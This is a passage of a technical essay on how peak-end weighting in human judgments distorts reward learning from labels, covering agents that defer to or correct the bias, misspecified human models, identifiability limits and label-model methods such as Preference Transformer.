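If the best moment so far is a 6, a good dinner at the new restaurant gives a score of 12 and a bad one gives (6 + 0)/2 = 3, for an average of 7.5. The earlier 6 raises the score after a bad dinner enough to make the gamble worthwhile, but a 2 would not. After a 12, the new restaurant can no longer raise the peak, so only its effect on the ending counts.

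A deferring agent must therefore carry the running peak in its state, the information on which it bases each decision. After every moment, it compares the new moment reward with the stored peak and keeps whichever is further from the neutral point. Its only reward comes at the end of the episode and equals the peak-end score. Standard training methods work again because the state now includes everything from the past that affects this reward.

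A single payment at the end makes it hard for the agent to learn which of its earlier actions earned the reward. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, give a general way to pay in instalments. After each moment, the agent receives the change in its score so far, and these changes add up to the final score. They prove that any policy has the same expected return in the converted problem as in the original one. Their formulas cover the maximum, the minimum and several other objectives, but not the peak-end score. The construction carries over to it, however, if the agent also stores the latest moment reward. For the discomfort series 2-5-8-4, with one more moment at 4, it gives:

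| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moment reward | −2 | −5 | −8 | −4 | −4 |
| Running peak | −2 | −5 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Score so far | −2 | −5 | −8 | −6 | −6 |
| Instalment | −2 | −3 | −3 | +2 | 0 |

The fourth moment is unpleasant but gets a reward of +2 because it improves the ending. The fifth moment feels the same and gets no reward. A learner that ignores peak-end effects would assign both moments the same positive reward.

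Training an agent on a peak seems practical. Nägele and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft while keeping its top speed low. Agents with the running maximum in their state consistently found a better trade-off between landing well and limiting top speed than agents penalized for speed at every step. Early and colleagues gave their agents the reward model's learned hidden state, which could replace a hand-written formula for the running maximum. On tasks that required other kinds of memory, these agents matched and sometimes outperformed agents given the true hidden state and rewards.

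When moment rewards vary by chance, a deferring agent is no longer indifferent to duration. A longer episode has more chances of a high peak, and an agent that can end the episode at any time will tend to wait for an unusually good moment and stop there.

Chance has a related effect when people choose repeatedly between the same options. *Decision-making with distorted memory* (Mitsokapas and Harris, 2021) models an agent that remembers only the best outcome each of two options has ever produced and usually picks the option with the higher one. The more often the agent tries an option, the more chances that option has to produce a high outcome, so the agent is biased towards whichever option it has already chosen most. If outcomes follow an exponential distribution, an option that averages 1 has an expected best outcome of 2.93 after ten tries, while an option that averages 1.5 has one of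 only 2.75 after three. The paper shows that the agent can become trapped in the worse option, and that for exponential outcomes a certain amount of randomness in its choices gives the best long-term returns.

If travellers chose hotels in this way, a deferring planner would keep booking the worse hotel because one stay there was superb. But the model is purely mathematical and leaves out endings. It also assumes that memories of old peaks never fade. Whether real people would keep choosing the worse option would depend on how quickly those memories fade.

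An agent that corrects for peak-end effects doesn't need to track the highest reward so far, but training may still lead it to overvalue peaks. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to estimate the value of two ten-step paths. One path gave a reward of 2 at every step. The other gave 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the others. With later rewards discounted by 5% per step, the steady path was worth 16.05 and the other 12.81. But the network valued the path with the peak more highly under some settings of λ, a number that controls how far training passes credit back to earlier steps. This happened with the simplest optimisation method, in which a large error causes a proportionally large change to the network. The bias disappeared with RMSprop, a method that scales such changes down.

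Veselý and colleagues present this as an explanation of the human peak-end rule, but one toy environment is far too little evidence for that. Their training objective also gives very little weight to errors late in a path. At λ = 0.3, one of the settings that produced the effect, the weight of the tenth error is 0.3⁹, or about 0.00002. The network may therefore have undervalued the steady path because it hardly learned from that path's later rewards. A designer who has removed the peak-end weighting from the labels should still check that training hasn't reintroduced something similar.

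### Simulated people who act on peaks

The worked examples have only a handful of options each. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much a wrong model of the human worsens reward inference across many small decision problems. They simulated humans with known rewards and known irrationalities and had a learner infer the rewards from the humans' actions, because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check what a learner has inferred.

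One of these, the "extremal" human, is based on research on duration neglect and cares about the highest reward along a path. A rational planner values an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of what follows. The extremal human instead uses

value = max(r, (1 − α) × r + α × future value)

averaged over the possible outcomes, where r is the immediate reward. With α = 1, this human looks for the highest reward anywhere ahead, and with α = 0 only for the next one. The formula has no term for the ending, so it represents only half of the peak-end rule.

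Chan and colleagues generated 20 random decision problems. Each had ten states and two actions, and each action could lead to either of two states. Three of the states carried rewards that the learner didn't know, each with four possible values, which makes 64 candidate reward functions. The learner watched the simulated human for 3, 15 or 30 steps and updated the probability of each candidate by Bayes' rule. Its log loss was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true candidate. If all 64 start out equally likely, a learner that learns nothing has a log loss of ln 64 = 4.16.

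The learner did very badly when it wrongly assumed noisy rationality, meaning a human who maximises the sum of rewards apart from random errors. Its inferences could be worse than its starting probabilities. More data corrects for random errors but not for a consistent deviation. Suppose an extremal human keeps choosing a route with rewards of 0, 0, 5, 0 and 0 over a route with a reward of 3 at each of its five steps. A learner that assumes the human sums rewards has to conclude that the one good state is worth more than all five steps of the other route together, and it becomes more certain each time the human repeats the choice.

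When the learner had the right model, irrationality often helped it. For every kind of irrationality except a distorted perception of gains and losses, Chan and colleagues found a setting at which the simulated human, including the extremal one, revealed more about the rewards than a rational human did. An irrational human may take different routes under reward functions that would all lead a rational human to take the same route, so the choice of route can reveal which function is true. A correcting learner can therefore treat peak-weighted behaviour as evidence about the reward.

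The learner's model of irrationality also doesn't have to be exact. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of irrationality but the wrong parameter value still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. The same might hold for labels, judging by the cold-water example. Suppose the labels come from people with w = 0.5, and the learner assumes w = 0.4. It predicts that 77% will choose the long trial, when the true share is 73%. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a predicted distribution is from the true one, is 0.004. A model that uses the plain sum of the true moment rewards fits best with β = 0, which predicts an even split. Its divergence is 0.11, nearly thirty times as large.

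These experiments studied how the extremal human chooses actions by looking ahead, whereas a labeller rates an episode after it ends. Most of the evidence for the peak-end rule concerns judgments made afterwards, and someone who rates a holiday by its best day may still plan the next one sensibly. The results therefore show that a wrong model of a peak-seeking human can cause very large errors in the learned reward, but not how much error the plain-sum assumption causes when the learner receives ratings.

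The extremal human also does not quite maximise peaks. Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, explain that replacing the sum with a maximum in this kind of formula is exact only when outcomes are deterministic. In their example, an agent first receives a reward of 6, then chooses between a gamble that gives 12 or 0 and a safer one that gives 9 or 7, with equal probabilities. Because the highest reward can't be below 6, the riskier gamble has an expected maximum of (12 + 6)/2 = 9, and the safer one has 8. The formula averages each gamble before comparing it with the 6, so it values the riskier one at 6 and the safer one at 8, and wrongly picks the safer one.

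Chan and colleagues' random problems involve chance, so their extremal human is probably more cautious than someone who maximised the expected peak. This matters more for which human they simulated than for their comparison of learners, because the learner with the right model used the same formula as the human.

### Later work on wrong models

Later work included comparisons, the most common form of label in reward learning. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested demonstrations, choices between two episodes, and decisions to stop a robot. They first estimated β from feedback on known rewards, then used it to infer unknown ones. This worked better than setting β to 1, even when the simulated people had systematic biases, and the results held in a study with real people. Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating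 it, because a learner that expects few errors gives too much weight to people's mistakes.

This seems to contradict Chan and colleagues, who found that assuming noisy rationality can be worse than learning nothing. But they fixed β at 10, whereas Ghosal and colleagues fitted it to the person. Fitting β reduces the harm from a wrong model but doesn't correct the model. In the cold-water experiment, most students chose the trial with the lower sum of moment rewards. If β were fitted using the true moment rewards, the best nonnegative value would therefore be zero, and the learner would infer nothing from such choices. It would no longer conclude that painful water is good, but it would also lose the information that a correcting learner could extract.

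Other wrong assumptions about people can reverse the inferred reward in a similar way. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines learners that are wrong about which options a person had. If a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because they couldn't judge a cheaper one on its merits, a learner that doesn't realise this will infer that the shopper values the packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's feedback looks to the learner like the worst possible feedback under the true reward, so the learner updates strongly towards the opposite reward. The paper also finds that some wrong assumptions do much less harm than others, so a designer who cannot find the right model may still be able to pick a safer wrong one.

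Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a better model of people does not always produce a better reward. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a human whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The construction is artificial, because it changes the human's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data.

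Under an additional condition, they prove that the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average divergence between the real human and the learner's model of the human. In their experiments with simulated biases, and with real people's demonstrations in a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in that model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

The condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere, with no jumps or flat stretches. If the same condition is applied to labels, the peak-end rule can violate it by producing both. For example, an episode with one moment at −8, one at +7 and a neutral ending scores −4 when w = ½. If the +7 rises to +9, it replaces the −8 as the peak, and the score jumps to 4.5. In an episode that is unpleasant throughout, a moment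 that is neither the peak nor the end can change without affecting the score, until it becomes bad enough to be the new peak. Hong and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a correcting learner with a slightly wrong w will recover nearly the right moment rewards, even if it predicts the labels almost perfectly.

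## Why labels alone cannot show whether the weighting is an error

A designer who wants to correct peak-end effects needs to know how labellers combine the moments of an episode into a judgment, and whether combining them that way is a mistake. Labels provide a good deal of evidence about how people combine moments, but none about whether they are mistaken. Someone who misjudges an episode and someone who really does care most about peaks and endings can give identical labels.

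### Telling a sum from a peak-end rule

A learner that assumes a plain sum can explain the cold-water choices only by giving the long trial's extra half minute a positive total. It then predicts that most people would choose that half minute alone over no immersion. The half minute starts near −8 and ends at −6, so the peak-end rule gives it a remembered score of about −7, compared with 0 for no immersion. With β = 1, the rule predicts that fewer than one person in a thousand would choose it.

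In *Back to Bentham*, Kahneman and colleagues assume that the extra time at the end of the procedure in the colonoscopy trial was "certainly less preferred than the alternative of removing the instrument". If they are right, the extra minutes made patients remember the procedure as less unpleasant, but would have been worse than nothing by themselves. Adding up a fixed reward for each moment cannot produce both results.

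A labeller who averages the moments would also prefer the long trial and reject the half minute by itself. A researcher can tell averaging from the peak-end rule by changing only the middle of an episode. Moment rewards of −8, −2, −2 and −6 average −4.5, while −8, −7, −7 and −6 average −7. Both episodes have a peak-end score of −7, so a labeller who follows the peak-end rule is indifferent between them, while one who averages prefers the first.

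These tests assume that a moment's reward does not depend on what came before it. Without that assumption, labels cannot rule out that people are adding up rewards. For the discomfort series 2-5-8-4, the instalments worked out in the previous section were −2, −3, −3 and +2, which add up to the peak-end score of −6. Someone who felt those amounts, including real pleasure when the pain eased, and added them up would judge the series just like someone who felt −2, −5, −8 and −4 and followed the peak-end rule. Any episode can be split into instalments this way, so the two people would agree on every comparison. Reports made during the episode can distinguish them. The students in the cold-water study still reported considerable discomfort on their dials at the end of the long trial, which is hard to reconcile with the last half minute feeling good.

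### What peak-end labels leave out

Suppose the designer has established that labellers follow the peak-end rule and knows the weight w. A correcting learner still has to recover every moment reward, and many of them do not affect the labels. Imagine a 20-minute medical procedure with one minute at −8 and the last minute at −2. With w = ½, the remembered score is −5 whether the other 18 minutes were at −1 or at −7, but the sum of the moment rewards is −28 in the first case and −136 in the second.

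The learner can get information about those minutes only if the same states are the peak or the ending of some other episode. A designer can arrange this by cutting clips from longer recordings and ending them at many different points. This is often impossible when people rate complete episodes, because those tend to end in similar states. A delivery robot's run, for example, nearly always ends at somebody's door.

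In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions would produce the same data, even if the data were infinite, and whether the differences between those functions matter for the intended use. If labellers compare discounted sums of reward and their errors follow the logistic formula, comparisons of all possible fragments of behaviour determine the reward of every step that can occur. Comparisons of complete episodes don't fully determine how reward is divided between earlier and later steps, but this doesn't change which behaviour is best.

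Peak-end labels contain no information about moments other than the peak and the end. They can still be sufficient for an agent that defers to them, because it needs only the remembered score, which those other moments do not affect. They can be insufficient for an agent that corrects them, because it has to add up all the moments, including the ones the labels leave out.

The same difficulty can arise when correcting other biases. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows this for people who discount the near future especially steeply. Suppose someone gives a reward one step away half the weight of an immediate one. If we add 1 to the reward for entering a state and subtract 2 from the reward for leaving it at the next step, this person is as willing to enter as before, since 1 − ½ × 2 = 0. For an agent that corrects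 the discount factor to 0.9, the same change is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so it may stay out. An observer cannot tell from the person's behaviour which reward is the true one, but the corrected agent's behaviour depends on it.

The neutral point causes a similar problem. Suppose the learner adds 10 to every moment reward in the worked cold-water example and takes the peak to be the worst moment:

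| | Original rewards | Every reward raised by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered score, short trial | −8 | 2 |
| Remembered score, long trial | −7 | 3 |
| Predicted share choosing the long trial | 73% | 73% |
| Sum, short trial | −480 | 120 |
| Sum, long trial | −690 | 210 |

The gap between the remembered scores is still 1, so both sets of rewards fit the labels equally well. But the correcting agent picks the short trial with the original rewards and the long trial with the raised ones, because the extra half minute averages −7 and adding any constant above 7 makes it pleasant on average.

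If labellers add up moments, comparing episodes of different lengths would solve this problem. Raising every reward by 10 adds 600 to the short trial's sum and 900 to the long trial's, which would change the labels. But a peak-end score is a weighted average whose weights add up to 1, so adding a constant to every reward raises every score by the same amount, however long the episode. With peak-end labellers, the insensitivity that Knox and colleagues describe for clips of equal length therefore extends to clips of any length.

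Knox and colleagues suggest that this insensitivity may partly explain why researchers commonly make all episodes the same length. With equal lengths, a correcting agent doesn't need the neutral point, but it also can't choose whether to prolong an episode, the decision on which correcting and deferring disagree most visibly.

The result changes if the peak is the moment furthest from the neutral point, as in the original formula. After the increase, the long trial's peak is its last moment, at +4, so it scores 4 and the short trial scores 2. The predicted share rises from 73% to 88%. With enough comparisons, a learner could in principle use such differences to locate the neutral point. But it would have to rely on the formula's exact rule for choosing the peak when an episode is close to neutral or mixes pleasant and unpleasant moments, and there is little evidence for that rule.

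A correcting learner therefore needs some other evidence of where zero lies. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that observed behaviour has the same limit, since it leaves a constant in the reward undetermined unless someone observes the reward or value directly in at least one state. Comparisons with an empty episode can provide this evidence. Skalse and colleagues include them among the comparisons that determine the reward, because the rewards in an empty episode sum to 0. The choice between the half minute by itself and no immersion could do the same for peak-end labels if the person regards nothing happening as neutral, which a bored student might not.

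When the moment rewards are feelings, a researcher can also ask people about them directly. Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, argues that the scale from bad to good has a natural zero, "neither pleasant nor unpleasant". Kahneman and colleagues compare it with temperature. Someone who keeps one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a slightly warmer pail will eventually feel neither heat nor cold in either hand. Different stimuli can feel neutral in different contexts, but the neutral feeling stays the same, so the learner needs people's reports and cannot assign zero to a particular water temperature. A robot stacking boxes provides no such feeling, so somebody has to decide what counts as a neutral second of its behaviour.

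### Two readings of the same labels

Now suppose that all of this has succeeded, and the designer knows every moment reward, the neutral point and w. The labels are still compatible with different views of what the person wants:

| Reading | What the person values | How the label comes about | Share choosing the long trial | Better trial for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The sum of the moments | Looking back, the person substitutes the peak-end score | 73% | Short |
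| Preference | The peak-end score | The person reports this value accurately | 73% | Long |
| Contrary | The negative of the peak-end score | The person reports the opposite of what they value | 73% | Short |

The table uses the cold-water trials, but the readings predict the same labels for every other pair of episodes too. If a learner starts by giving the error and preference readings equal probability, they will still be equally probable after a million labels, because each label is equally likely under both. Nobody would take the contrary reading seriously, but it fits the labels just as well, so the reason for rejecting it must come from something other than the labels.

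These readings are an instance of a general result about behaviour that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The paper describes a person by a reward function and a "planner", the procedure that turns the reward into actions and contains all the person's biases. Even an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation cannot work out both from that behaviour alone, because for any reward function there is a planner that would produce the same behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. Giving a label is also an action, so the result applies to labels, with a procedure for judging episodes in place of the planner.

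Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Some absurd pairs are about as short as any pair that fits the behaviour. In one, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner ignores it. In another, the person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Reversing the signs in any pair, so that the person tries to minimise the opposite reward, also barely lengthens the program. These results hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, though Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could invent a language in which the results fail.

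They also argue, without proving it, that any description people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias acts and when. In the peak-end case, the preference reading is probably simpler than the error reading, because it needs one formula instead of two. But a learner that chose readings for their simplicity would treat every bias as a preference and conclude that people never make mistakes.

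The learner needs a "normative assumption", a belief about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which nobody can derive from observation alone. A learner that assumes every minute of pain matters equally, whether or not the person remembers it, will treat the weighting as an error, while one that assumes people know best what their experiences were worth to them will treat it as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, so they must already share many such assumptions.

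Kahneman and colleagues explicitly assume that a moment's weight doesn't depend on when it occurs, and their theory applies only where "a separate value judgment" has made experienced utility a relevant standard. Experiments show that people violate this standard, but the violation counts as an error only if someone has already adopted the standard.

Evidence about how people reach their judgments might help show whether the weighting is an error. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice, who has a strong hand at poker, stays in the game against Bob. She may want to win money and have estimated her chances from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are opposites, but they lead to the same action. Someone who could read the algorithm in Alice's head might tell them apart, if its parts were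 what they appeared to be. For labels, the corresponding evidence would be about what labellers remember. A labeller who has forgotten the middle of an episode has plausibly overlooked something. But on average the cold-water students knew which trial had lasted longer, so forgetting the duration does not explain their choices.

Weaker assumptions can rule out the absurd pairs of planner and reward. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) simulated people moving around small grids and trained a neural network to learn both how they planned and what they wanted. Without any starting assumption about the planner, the network predicted 72% of the moves of a simulated person who planned perfectly, more than any other method they tried, but an agent that used the inferred reward earned only 2.6% of the maximum. When they first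 trained the network to imitate perfect planners, it predicted fewer of the moves, 64%, but the agent earned 88.5% of the maximum.

However, assuming that people are close to perfect would unfairly favour the preference reading of the peak-end effect, on which their labels contain only random errors. Shah and colleagues' other approach is more promising. They gave the learner some tasks with known rewards so that it could learn the person's biases before inferring unknown rewards in other tasks. A designer could imitate this by showing people episodes in which every moment pays a stated amount of money and asking which episode paid more. Anyone who neglected duration there would be making an error by any standard. To apply the finding to pain or to a robot's behaviour, the designer would have to assume that people judge those episodes the same way and that the total is the right standard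 for them too.

### Tests of a real preference

A designer might instead look for signs that a label expresses a real preference. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the labels used to train language models do not express one, because people answer questions they have no opinion on or form an opinion on the spot. They take four signs of a genuine preference from survey research: it is stable over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does, and fits the person's related attitudes.

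Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether people rated consistently in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases where the same person's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One person rated a chatbot's friendly answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no preference at all, 14 a preference constructed on the spot, four a confusion about the task and one a real but unsettled preference. They classified the cases using their own view of which preferences were plausible, and they note that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently. They also examined only inconsistent ratings, so the proportions cannot be generalized to all labels.

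One check of whether ratings are robust to wording used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one version of a request about running a nuclear reactor unsafely and 0 to the other.

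Such inconsistency can affect the learned reward. People with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others did, and removing the highly inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The remaining labels may not have been better, because inconsistency was measured by how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme, relative to a random baseline for that person. Someone who carefully distinguished mild prompts from serious ones could therefore appear inconsistent, while someone who gave every prompt on a theme 95 would appear consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering labels this way produces better reward models.

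A labeller who follows the peak-end rule would probably pass a stability test. Colonoscopy patients neglected duration a month after the procedure just as they had on the day, so their answers were unlikely to be random, but they could still be consistently wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues recognise this limit and give the example of someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", which no consistency check will detect. In the same way, a labeller might always take "Which run went better?" to mean "Which run ended better?". The labeller would then be reporting a genuine preference, but not answering the question the designer asked.

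The evidence is mixed on whether duration neglect depends on how the question is presented. Kahneman and colleagues describe a second version of the film experiment, in which viewers ranked the unpleasant clips for a videotape meant to cause future viewers as little unpleasantness as possible. Duration had no effect on these rankings either, even though the question was substantially different. But duration neglect disappeared when Liersch and McKenzie showed people graphs instead of numbers. This result still doesn't show which judgment is right, because a graph might correct an oversight or might make length seem more important than people really think it is.

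Peak-end judgments also predict behaviour fairly well, since people tend to repeat the experiences they remember as better. But people base those choices on the same memories as their labels, so the choices are not independent evidence that the labels are correct.

Asking people to reflect on the weighting itself gives more direct evidence, because it can show which preferences they endorse. According to Kahneman and colleagues, people "universally agree that duration is a relevant attribute" once someone draws their attention to it. This counts against the strongest form of the preference reading, in which duration has no value. It doesn't establish that people want a plain sum, since someone can think that duration matters and still want the ending to count for more than other moments.

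A researcher could show the cold-water students the dial readings from both trials, point out that the long trial contained everything in the short one, and ask them to choose again. A designer who trusts reflective judgments would then have a good reason to correct the labels if most students switched to the short trial, and to defer to them if most still chose the long one. Trusting reflective judgments is a normative assumption, though many people on both sides might accept it.

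The answers could also depend on how the researcher prompts the reflection. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument, and other research in which question order affected how people assessed their own values. So the researcher would need to give the students arguments for both trials, in different orders, and check whether they reached the same answer each time.

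## Methods for removing peak-end weighting from labels

A designer can try to correct peak-end effects at four points: before people give their labels, in the label model, in the loss that fits rewards to the labels, or while the agent trains on the learned reward. The experiments below dealt with other distortions, and none used labels known to follow the peak-end rule, so their results apply only to the extent that the peak-end rule resembles those distortions.

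### Before the label

The simplest method changes only what labellers see. In the human experiments of *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, people compared two short videos playing side by side. The videos looped and there was no time limit, so people could rewatch any part before choosing. Bewley and Lecue hoped that this would "partially mitigate the peak-end effect".

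Looping clips should reduce peak-end weighting if peaks and endings dominate because labellers forget the rest. That explanation is doubtful, since Varey and Kahneman's subjects neglected duration even when they judged a short list of numbers. Looping might also weaken the influence of the ending, because a loop has no natural last moment, but a near-collision would still be the most intense moment.

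If any peak-end weighting remains after the looping, it spreads through the learned reward. Bewley and Lecue's algorithm estimates a score for each episode, then gives every time step an equal share of it. If a ten-step episode scores 10 because of one brilliant step, each step gets a credit of 1, including the nine ordinary ones. An ordinary state loses this undeserved credit only if it also appears in episodes without a brilliant step.

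A graph might work better than a loop, since Liersch and McKenzie found that graphs eliminated duration neglect. Plotting one requires moment-by-moment values, which labellers could supply by turning a dial as they watch, as the cold-water students did. But the learner could then add up the readings itself and would no longer need the overall judgment.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people combine moments. Their labellers first learned a game in which a delivery van loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Because everyone knew the points, the researchers could check whether a label favoured the clip with the higher sum. They tested four ways of moving people towards the plain-sum model:

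| Change | Labellers (changed / control) | Labels matching the sum, control | Labels matching the sum, changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's sum on the screen | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Train people to compare sums | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Same training, then labels in a new game | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Reword the question | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |

The display is only a proof of concept, because a designer who could show the true sums would not need to learn a reward. In the training, people saw a running "score so far", calculated it for three clips, and practised on pairs of clips with feedback. The instructions also warned them not to choose a path because it looked likely to earn more later. The trained labellers then said which path had the highest score so far, while the control group said which path they preferred, so the effect combines the training with a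 more direct question. In the last row, the question "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" had a smaller effect by itself.

All four differences were statistically significant, but three of the comparisons had only nine or ten people in each group. Each person labelled about 50 pairs, so a few unusual labellers could have changed the percentages considerably.

The distortion that this training reduced was labellers' tendency to look ahead. Suppose two vans start five moves from the destination. One makes three moves away from it and collects two coins, for a sum of −1. The other makes three moves towards it and collects none, for a sum of −3. The plain-sum model ranks the first van higher. But if there are no other coins, the first van, now eight moves away, can finish with at most 41 points, while the second, two moves away, can finish with 45. Labellers in the control group tended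 to judge the vans by how well they could still finish. In the training experiment, 68.8% of their labels matched a model based on regret, which measures how far each move falls short of the best one available, and 53.7% matched the sum.

An ending can therefore influence a label because it determines what can happen next. Training people to add up points removes this information along with any peak-end effect. Labellers trained this way seem to have noticed the loss. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, they averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, while people trained on regret averaged 6.3 for their own rule. A later section covers whether designers should train people to give judgments they only half agree with.

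The experiments show that people can change how they combine moments when they get clear instructions. But the material was easy, since each clip showed only a few moves and each event was worth a known number of points, whereas someone watching a robot clear a table has no point values to add up. The clips in a pair were also meant to be equally long, so the experiments provide no evidence about duration neglect.

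Labels that matched the sum more closely usually produced better rewards, except when labellers were trained in the same game. A learner that assumed a plain sum often failed to find a good reward from these labellers' choices, even though three quarters of the choices matched that assumption. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected that the cause was a missing neutral point, because their randomly generated clips included too few pairs in which one van reached the destination early and the other kept driving. When they added 50 artificial labels for such pairs, the learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour more often. A designer who gets people to add up moments must therefore also choose comparisons that identify the neutral point.

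### In the label model

A designer can also leave people's judgments as they are and change how the learner interprets them. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) inferred preferences and biases together. In one example, someone heading for a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and gives in to temptation. Their learner uses Bayes' rule to find combinations of preferences and biases that make the observed choices likely. It can therefore infer that the person prefers the café but discounts the future in a way that makes nearby doughnuts hard to resist.

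The same approach could estimate the weight w in the peak-end formula. Suppose the learner is given the moment rewards and starts with equal probabilities for w = ½ and w = 0, where w = 0 means that only the ending counts. It uses ten labels, each comparing an episode of 8, 2, 5 and 5 with one of four 5s. If w = 0, both episodes score 5, and the first has a 50% chance of being chosen. If w = ½, they score 6.5 and 5, and the first has an 82% chance of being chosen when β = 1. If eight of the ten labels favour the first episode, the odds become about 6.8 to 1 for w = ½. When the moment rewards are also unknown, the learner has to estimate them at the same time and needs far more varied comparisons.

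This method only finds biases that the designer has described in advance. Shah and colleagues avoided this limitation by training a network to learn people's biases. But without a starting assumption about how people plan, the network inferred a nearly useless reward, even though it predicted their behaviour well. More recent networks that learn from labels how moments combine into an overall judgement could fail in the same way.

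Early and colleagues add up the rewards from their recurrent network, with its running memory of the episode, to predict a rating:

rating = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

where Rₜ depends on the state and action at step t and on the memory. In their experiments the memory consisted of two numbers. The network receives whole episodes with one rating each, and adjusts its rewards and its memory together to minimise the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings.

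Memory made a large difference in tasks that required it. In one task, a treasure was worth something only if the agent had already picked up a key, but the recorded state contained only the agent's position. A model without memory predicted the ratings with a mean squared error of 7.76, while the two best models with memory had errors of about 0.4. The network that Early and colleagues favoured also tolerated noise. When they randomly swapped ratings between episodes, they had to swap at least 30% in nearly every test before it did as badly as the model without memory did on perfect ratings. However, random swaps have no consistent direction, so these tests provide little evidence about labels that are all biased in the same direction.

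If the ratings followed the peak-end rule, this network could learn to predict them perfectly without removing the rule. For the discomfort series 2-5-8-4, it could learn the instalments −2, −3, −3 and +2. Early and colleagues keep the memory when they train agents, so with peak-end ratings their method would produce an agent that defers to the peak-end effect.

A designer could turn it into a correcting one simply by resetting the memory before every step, which Early and colleagues do not try. The network would then treat each moment as the start of a new episode, and the peak-end score of a one-moment episode equals its moment reward. Its rewards for the same series become −2, −5, −8 and −4, which sum to −19, the experienced total. This depends on accurate predictions for one-moment episodes, so the training data would need to include some very short clips.

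Resetting the memory also erases facts that matter. In the task with the key, the agent would always appear to have no key, and the treasure would always seem worthless. The designer has to work out which parts of the memory record the state of the world and which describe how the labeller forms a judgment. This may be feasible when the memory holds only two numbers. When Early and colleagues plotted the memory of their favoured network, the states with and without the key formed separate groups. A larger memory would be much harder to interpret.

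Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, separate weights from rewards explicitly. They cite Kahneman's work as evidence that people are highly sensitive to remarkable moments, and replace the plain sum with a weighted one:

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

The network learns from pairs of clips and people's choices between them. For each of the H steps in a clip, it calculates a reward r from the clip up to that step and a weight w from the whole clip. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Each clip's score is the weighted sum of its rewards, and the two scores go into the usual Bradley-Terry formula.

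This label model can come very close to the peak-end rule. For an episode with rewards of 8, 2, 5 and 5, weights of ½, 0, 0 and ½ give the peak-end score of 6.5. The agents, however, train on the rewards alone. Without the weights, this episode is worth 20, the same as four 5s, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one with the peak. Kim and colleagues do not present this as a way to remove a bias, and they mention using the weights in agent training as future work. But if the network separates weights from rewards as in this example, the agent corrects the peak-end effect rather than deferring to it.

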